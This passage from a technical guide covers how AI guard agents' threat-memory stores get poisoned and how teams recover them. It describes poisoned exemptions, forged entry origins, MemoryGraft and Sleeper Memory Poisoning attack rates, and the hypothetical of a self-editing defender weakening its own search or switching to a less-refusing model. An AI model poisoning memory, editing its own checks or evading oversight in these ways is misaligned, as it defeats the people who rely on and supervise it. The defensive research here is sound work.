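A person can confirm each entry before it takes effect, as Sangfor's staff do for each new threat. This is harder when a store adds dozens of rules a day, so the team could reserve human checks for the entries that would do the most damage if wrong. A mistaken rule that blocks mortgage questions soon leads to complaints, but a mistaken exemption lets attacks through unnoticed. Exemptions should therefore have priority over blocking rules for human approval. A blocking rule that would affect a large share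 of ordinary traffic should also need approval.

These restrictions are sensible, but the experiments described here didn't test read-only access or human confirmation separately. How well they work will depend on whether reviewers can recognise a misleading entry, and Xie and colleagues' examples show that such entries can look very ordinary.

### Scoring entries by value and origin

An automatic check can use a record of each entry's origin. The record should show who or what wrote the entry, which events it came from, who approved it and any later changes.

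Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, use origin as part of a score that decides which memories an agent keeps. They designed their system, CURATOR, for small models running on devices with little memory. For each entry it calculates

score = (V − λH) ÷ b

- V is the entry's estimated value. It depends on how likely the agent is to retrieve the entry, how much it improves the agent's answers and how much shorter it is than the original record.
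- H is the estimated harm. It is higher for entries that are too specific to distant tasks and for entries of doubtful origin.
- λ sets how much harm counts against value.
- b is the size of the entry.

An entry's origin looks more doubtful if it came from outside, reads like an injected instruction or has repeatedly reinforced itself across sessions.

Suppose a genuine rule has a value of 0.6 and a harm of 0.1, and a poisoned rule of the same size has a value of 0.8 and a harm of 0.9. With λ = 0, harm is ignored and the poisoned rule scores higher, 0.8 against 0.6. With λ = 1, harm is subtracted in full, so the genuine rule scores 0.5 and the poisoned one −0.1. A filter based only on usefulness would keep the poisoned rule, because attackers make such rules look useful.

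In tests with four poisoned entries, 75% of attacks succeeded when the agent kept every entry, and none did when it used the full score. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the score that depends on origin, attack success returned to 75% and accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so the protection came from the origin check. The check was weaker when attackers forged an entry's origin to make it look like the agent's own work. With fifteen such entries, 30% of attacks succeeded. The tests also used small models, with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters.

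A team would have to adapt this method for a threat store. The bank's forty transcripts came from outside and contain an attacker's instructions, so the score could mark the store's most useful records as poison. The team could record that staff confirmed a transcript and give that approval more weight than the source of the text. Or it could give the guard only rules written from the transcripts and keep the transcripts in an archive the guard never reads. The second option would lose some protection if the transcripts add something the rules miss.

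The value estimate is also a poor fit because it favours entries that resemble recent requests, so the system might delete the record of an old attack that could still return. Text takes little space, so a defender on an ordinary server can use the estimate to decide what to trust but not what to delete.

### Predicting which entries will cause harm

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, combine origin records with a prediction of what an entry will do in the current task. To train the predictor, they first measured the effects of many entries directly:

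1. Save the state of the agent and its surroundings just before it would use an entry.
2. Run the task with the original entry.
3. Return to the saved state and run the task again with a version of the entry that no longer recommends any action.
4. Mark the entry as an attack risk if the attack succeeds only with the original. Mark it as a risk to the task if the agent completes its legitimate work only with the neutral version.

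The predictor learns from these results and from a map of the actions, files and tasks connected to each entry. It then scores every entry the agent retrieves. If the risk is too high, a language model rewrites the entry and the predictor scores it again. ExpGuard withholds any entry that still looks risky after a set number of attempts.

When set to wrongly flag 10% of harmless entries, the predictor caught 69–76% of the risky ones. If 100 of 1,000 retrieved entries were risky, it would catch about 70 to 75 of them and wrongly flag 90 harmless ones. These false alarms do less harm if the flagged entries are rewritten rather than deleted, but a language model would then keep editing good threat rules, and some edits might remove a detail that the guard needs.

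Chen and colleagues also compared ExpGuard with other defences while agents worked on three sets of tasks. They tested three attacks: overwriting memory entries directly, disguising harmful entries as past successes (MemoryGraft), and Sleeper Memory Poisoning. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the three task sets.

| Defence | Direct overwriting | MemoryGraft | Sleeper Memory Poisoning |
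|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 58.1% | 60.6% |
| PIGuard, which detects injected instructions | 21.1% | 46.9% | 53.4% |
| OWASP Agent Memory Guard | 20.3% | 42.0% | 46.9% |
| A-MemGuard | 22.2% | 15.5% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, checking and rewriting entries | 19.0% | 27.2% | 34.1% |
| ExpGuard | 13.1% | 12.7% | 19.5% |

PIGuard more than halved the success rate of direct overwriting but did little against the other two attacks, probably because their entries look less like commands. A strong general-purpose model did better than PIGuard but still missed many of those entries, so screening a store for suspicious wording is not enough. ExpGuard did best in every column, and agents completed more of their legitimate tasks with it. But roughly one in five Sleeper Memory Poisoning attacks still succeeded against it, and an attacker who studied the predictor might succeed more often.

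The replay method could be useful even without the predictor. If the bank suspects an entry, it can run the same saved requests with the original entry and with a neutral version of it before the entry goes into service. This directly tests whether the entry makes the guard more permissive.

### A layer the defender can't edit

Changes to the software around a frozen model can also change the model's behaviour. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve an agent's workflow for programming tasks. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow seemed harmless: it made three attempts at each task and combined them. But this tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when the detail was harmful.

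A defender that can edit its own software could make changes like this without anyone noticing. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into two layers to limit the damage. The agent can rewrite the upper layer, which includes its prompts, tools and memory search. It can't edit the lower layer, which holds its passwords, its full history and a program called the guardian, except to add to the history. Earlier versions of its memories remain available. New code runs only if the guardian activates it.

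This preserves evidence well but does much less to preserve behaviour. By default, the guardian checks only that the new code builds. Memory search is in the editable layer, so an agent could keep every record of the bank's half-finished tables but change its search so that it never finds them. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that future guardians could test the new behaviour or ask a person for approval. Their experiments measured costs and completed tasks, and didn't include poisoned memories or attacks on the protected layer.

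Ouroboros has stricter checks. The agent reads a written constitution at the start of every task and can't replace it, and ordinary edits can't change the files that govern its permissions. A panel of language models reviews each proposed change to its code. The system takes a digital fingerprint of the change before and after the review, and cancels it if the fingerprints don't match. The operators' stop command and the agent's spending limit both work outside the agent.

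Razzhigaev and colleagues also treat the agent's choice of model as a safety issue. An agent that can switch models might pick one that refuses less, and then even the weights are no longer fixed. Ouroboros therefore records any such switch as a configuration change.

The evidence for these controls comes mainly from one agent that ran for 161 days and talked with about 3,600 people. It attempted 1,522 reviewed changes to itself, and reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of such attempts. The block rate doesn't measure how many harmful changes got through, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. They recorded no case of the agent resisting shutdown. The agent was able to work under these controls for months, but since this wasn't a controlled test against attackers, it doesn't show that the controls would withstand a determined attack.

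An AI defender's protected layer should include the weights, the written policy, the code that searches the threat store, the similarity threshold and the rules about who may write to the store. The search code, threshold and write rules all affect which attacks the defender stops. If the defender could lower its own search limit from three rules to zero, even an intact store would no longer help. The protected layer should also include the store's change history, because the team will need it to work out which entries to remove after an incident.

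## Choosing what to restore after a reset

With a change history and a clean baseline, a team can recover a defender without losing all its threat knowledge or bringing back the fault that led to the reset. The recovery has eight steps:

1. Isolate the defender. Put another checker in front of the service, stop all writes to the threat store and disconnect any other defenders that share it. Copy the weights, store and logs before changing anything.
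2. Restore the baseline, including the weights, written policy, search code and thresholds, but leave the store disconnected.
3. Date the earliest suspect change.
4. Sort the stored entries by origin and date.
5. Restore the entries the team can trust.
6. Rebuild the others from clean sources, or hold them back.
7. Test the defender with the store switched off and then with it on.
8. Return the defender to service in stages, and let it learn again only at the end.

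The copying comes early because a hasty deletion can destroy evidence. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends quarantining suspect records and tracing what came from them before deleting anything. None of these steps undoes harm outside the defender, so if the bank's guard let out account details, the bank still has to tell its customers.

Steps 3 to 6 come largely from database recovery. The usual fix for bad data is to restore an old backup, but the Microsoft paper *Recovery from “Bad” User Transactions* points out that this also undoes many valid transactions. Ammann, Jajodia and Liu developed algorithms that repair only the damaged data, including data damaged by legitimate transactions that relied on malicious ones. *ODAM*, by Luenam and Liu, describes a tool that does this for commercial databases. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, by Kim, Wang and colleagues,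 applies a similar idea to whole computers. Their system undoes an intruder's changes, then reruns the legitimate actions that those changes influenced.

The analogy is imperfect because a database can log which data a transaction read, whereas a language model may rely on only one of ten entries in its prompt, and the log won't show which.

### Why deleting the bad record is not enough

Suppose an attacker gets a false exemption into the bank's store, and the exemption tells the guard to allow half-finished tables labelled "staff training". Before anyone notices, the system merges the exemption into the general rule about tables, a weekly summary repeats it, and the team trains an adapter on the store's rules. Deleting the original entry leaves its influence in the general rule, the summary and the adapter.

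*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a learning agent may already have copied an attack into its memory, weights or tools by the time it is reset. Copies can also produce new material, since an agent may learn its next skill partly from a bad procedure it has reused (*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026).

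When source records are deleted, corrected or invalidated, ordinary memory systems can leave most of the affected records available to the agent. In the six systems that Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested in *MEMOREPAIR*, between 69.8% and 94.3% of these records stayed available. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the effect on answers, using an agent that had stored conclusions based on facts that later turned out to be wrong. When they corrected the facts but left the old conclusions in memory, the agent answered 90.7% of the test questions correctly. Removing those conclusions raised this to 99.6%.

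Trained weights need to be repaired separately from the record store. Zhao and colleagues tested this on an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model. Repairing only the store stopped the agent from using outdated records, but the adapter suppressed only 12.5% of the material it was supposed to forget, up from 8.7% before the repair. Repairing only the adapter raised suppression to 85.7%, but the agent used outdated records 83.4% of the time. Repairing both raised suppression to 86.4% and stopped the agent from using outdated records. A team that has kept its training archive can instead retrain the adapter without the bad records.

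### What a record of descent contains

To find everything that came from a bad entry, the team needs a record of how each entry came about. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, have their agent log which memories and observations it used at each step, and which entries it created, updated, merged or replaced. A threat store could use these fields:

| Field | Use during recovery |
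|---|---|
| Identifier, version and time of every change | Restores a February rule as it stood before an April edit |
| Source and approver | Separates rules that staff confirmed from text a customer supplied |
| Every entry or transcript behind it | Finds what came from a bad record |
| Type of change, such as a merge or deletion | Finds good rules that a bad entry replaced |
| Model version that wrote it | Finds everything a compromised version wrote |
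| Expiry date and limits on use | Stops a temporary exemption from becoming permanent |
| Training runs that used it | Identifies the adapters to rebuild |
| Independent confirmations | Shows which recent entries can return |

Limits on how a memory may be used are easily lost. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when agents consolidated their memories, they kept a claim but dropped its source's restrictions in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

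The order in which entries appeared doesn't show which ones were derived from a bad entry, since one written an hour later may have nothing to do with it. But missing links between entries are a serious problem. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links from their records, the repair missed 17.7% of the affected entries. Removing 5% raised that to 61.8%.

Chae and colleagues found that an incomplete record can sometimes be enough. They asked a language model to log only the memories that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links led to only about half of the entries that descended from a corrected fact, but to at least 95% of those that were wrong. The same number of links chosen at random reached about two-thirds. The missing links mattered less here because the logged facts nearly always settled the conclusion by themselves. But the test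 used simple yes-or-no facts and had no attacker. Links take up little space, so a defender's team should save them all and use the model's selection only to decide what to check first.

Some entries derived from a bad record are still correct. Wang and colleagues keep an entry if at least one unaffected source supports it. This check is risky for the bank's merged rule. It would keep the whole rule because two good transcripts support blocking the tables, even though only the attacker's entry supports the exemption. Chae and colleagues similarly criticise the check because a conclusion that depends on several facts can become wrong when just one of them changes. The bank should instead rewrite the rule from the two good transcripts.

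The order of repairs matters too. Zhao and colleagues first withdraw every affected entry so that the guard doesn't keep following bad rules during the repair. They then rebuild the entries that have enough clean support, starting with those that others depend on, and return each one to service only after it passes its checks. This process can leave gaps. On one set of tool-use tasks, it restored only 22–45% of the entries it could try to rebuild.

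### Safety rules that disappear

An AI agent that investigates alerts has to shorten its notes as they grow, and a summary may drop a rule such as "never unlock an account without a second person's approval". Later summaries build on the shortened notes, so the rule stays lost unless someone puts it back. Tracing a bad record won't reveal the missing rule. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a rule can be lost this way without any attacker.

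Summaries often seem to drop users' constraints. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests in which summaries kept an average of just 17% of them. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), models showed no unsafe behaviour in 100 runs with a summary that kept the limits, the same as with the full text, but unsafe behaviour rose substantially when the summary left the limits out.

The remedy is to insert the approved rules unchanged from their protected file after every summary and restore. Even a crude version helps. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a text-compression tool kept 55%, 18% and 2% of safety rules in three settings, and that a simple pattern search that put rules back raised these figures to 83%, 65% and 60%. A team with a list of its approved rules can check for each one by name. It should check even an old snapshot, because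 a rule may have disappeared before the snapshot was taken.

### An invented store of 1,000 entries

Suppose the bank's store has grown to 1,000 entries when staff discover the false exemption. They date the earliest suspect change to 10 May. The store gained 700 entries before that date and 300 after it. Independent evidence confirms 120 of the later entries. Of the other 180, 30 are bad, but staff don't know which.

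Independent evidence must come from outside the suspect system. For example, staff could replay a recorded attack against a clean copy of the baseline and check that the learned rule describes it correctly. A similar entry in the same store doesn't count, because one attacker could have planted both.

| Choice | Entries restored | Bad entries restored | Good entries missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | 0 | 0 | 970 |
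| Dated snapshot | 700 | 0 | 270 |
| Selective restoration | 820 | 0 | 150 |
| Full restoration | 1,000 | 30 | 0 |

Selective restoration is the best choice here. The 120 confirmed entries probably matter more than 120 typical entries would, because they describe the newest attacks. The 180 held back go into an archive that staff can examine but the guard can't search.

The main drawback of selective restoration is the time it takes. Sorting takes minutes if staff recorded their confirmations as the entries came in, but checking 120 entries now, at ten minutes each, takes 20 hours. The team could restore the dated snapshot first and add the other entries as staff confirm them. A full wipe makes sense mainly when the team can't trust any date, or when the store is small enough to rebuild quickly.

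All of this depends on the suspect date. Suppose the tampering really began on 20 April. The store gained 100 of the 700 older entries between then and 10 May. Of those 100, 10 are bad and 40 have independent confirmation.

| Choice | Suspect date left at 10 May | Suspect date moved to 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Full wipe | 0 entries | 0 entries |
| Dated snapshot | 700, including 10 bad | 600, none bad |
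| Selective restoration | 820, including 10 bad | 760, none bad |
| Full restoration | 1,000, including 40 bad | 1,000, including 40 bad |

Selective restoration doesn't protect against choosing too late a date, because it accepts every entry from before that date. But it loses fewer good entries when the team chooses an earlier date to be safe. If the tampering began on 10 May and the team chose 20 April, restoring a dated snapshot would lose 100 good entries, while selective restoration would lose only 60, which could be restored later. Because a bad exemption can do so much damage, the team could also require independent confirmation for every exemption, whatever its age.

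To find the date, the team can test saved copies of the store with the requests that exposed the fault. If there are 60 daily copies and the fault persisted once it appeared, the team can find the first faulty copy in about six tests by starting with the middle one and repeatedly halving the range. An entry that affects only rare requests may have been there longer, so the team should also check access logs. Liu and Jajodia, in *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance*, warn that accurate detection usually takes time, which can make the damage harder to contain. The team should therefore choose a date somewhat before the first visible symptom.

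### Tests of selective repair

Researchers have only recently begun to test recovery in AI agents. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's state, and none reported how well recovery worked after corruption.

Wang and colleagues have since compared several repairs on 150 invented shopping, travel and customer-support cases. Wiping the memory led to a correct answer in 40.7% of cases and destroyed every good memory. Their selective repair succeeded in 85.3% and kept all the good memories. But when they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent, 26.6% of the repaired cases failed again. Rerunning nearly all of the agent's work lowered this to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls.

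These results mostly concern the easier part of the job. The researchers told the system which memories were bad, and 141 of the 143 derived memories it considered still had a trusted source. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the system can date an attack or remove a long chain of memories derived from bad ones.

Agents do much worse when they have to clean up their own memory. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted malicious memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then asked the agents to repair the damage. On average, the agents removed the bad memory in 86.3% of cases, kept all the required good ones in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. A test that checks only whether the bad entry is gone will therefore miss most of the failures. A team also can't rely on a memory system's general reputation, because with A-MEM as the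 memory system and GPT-5.5 as the model, the rate of doing both was 93% in one agent program and 24% in another.

Sorting by origin also has some direct support. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, planted 30 bad entries in a memory store and compared seven recovery methods. A combined score measured how well each method removed bad entries, kept useful ones and prevented the bad ones from returning. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1, while software that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. No automatic method removed instructions hidden inside otherwise genuine entries from trusted sources without destroying good memories, so those entries went to a person for review. The test was small, and Munirathinam created both the memory format and the benchmark.

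None of these experiments tested a restored guard against attackers who were adapting to it. A defender's complete procedure is still a combination of database methods, small tests on agents and ordinary engineering practice.

### The acceptance test

Before the restored guard returns to service, the team runs four groups of cases with the memory store off and then on. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes similar paired comparisons to measure what an agent gains from its memory, and here they also help locate faults.

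| Test cases | If the guard fails with the store off | If the guard fails with the store on |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from before the baseline | The restore is incomplete or used the wrong copy; restore the baseline again | If it passed with the store off, an entry has made it more permissive; sort the entries again |
| Attacks from after the baseline | Expected, since the baseline hasn't learned them | A rule is missing or the search can't find it; rebuild the rule or repair the search |
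| Harmless cases | The baseline itself blocks too much; choose or approve another | If it passed with the store off, a rule is too broad; rewrite it or hold it back |
| Questions that probe values | The baseline is unfit for use; stop and investigate | If it passed with the store off, an entry has changed its priorities; check the suspect date and sort again |

Questions that probe values test whether the guard keeps to an approved limit under pressure. In one, a supposed manager might urgently ask for another customer's details. Another might tell the guard that the bank judges it by how few customers it blocks. Staff should include some legitimate requests and write down the correct answers before the test.

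If the guard misses only new attacks, the team has probably held back too much. If the guard passes the tests on old attacks, harmless cases and value questions with the store off but fails some of them with the store on, the team has probably restored too much. To find the entry responsible, the team can switch off half of the restored entries at a time.

After any repair, the team should rerun all four groups. The final run should use a fresh copy of the guard, because many of Wang and colleagues' repairs failed in a fresh agent.

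### Returning to service in stages

A guard that passes can first run in the background on a copy of the live traffic while another checker makes the decisions. Staff examine the cases where the two disagree. The restored guard then takes over for 5% of customers, while the other checker still reads the same messages. Later, the restored guard handles all the traffic, but the store stays read-only.

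Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a problem. If the service has 100,000 harmless conversations a day, a stage that covers 5% of them includes 5,000. A guard that wrongly blocks 0.1% of those makes about five mistakes a day, and one that wrongly blocks 0.2% makes about ten. The team can't reliably tell the two apart from one day of results, but it can from a week's totals of about 35 and 70. The team should also decide beforehand what would send the guard back a stage, such as missing an attack that the other checker caught.

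The team turns learning back on last, and a person approves every new entry for the first few weeks. The team then repeats the acceptance test, because a bad entry that survived the recovery may start to influence new ones. Staff can restore the 180 archived entries in small batches as they confirm them. If a batch of 20 makes the guard fail, the team has only those 20 to search.
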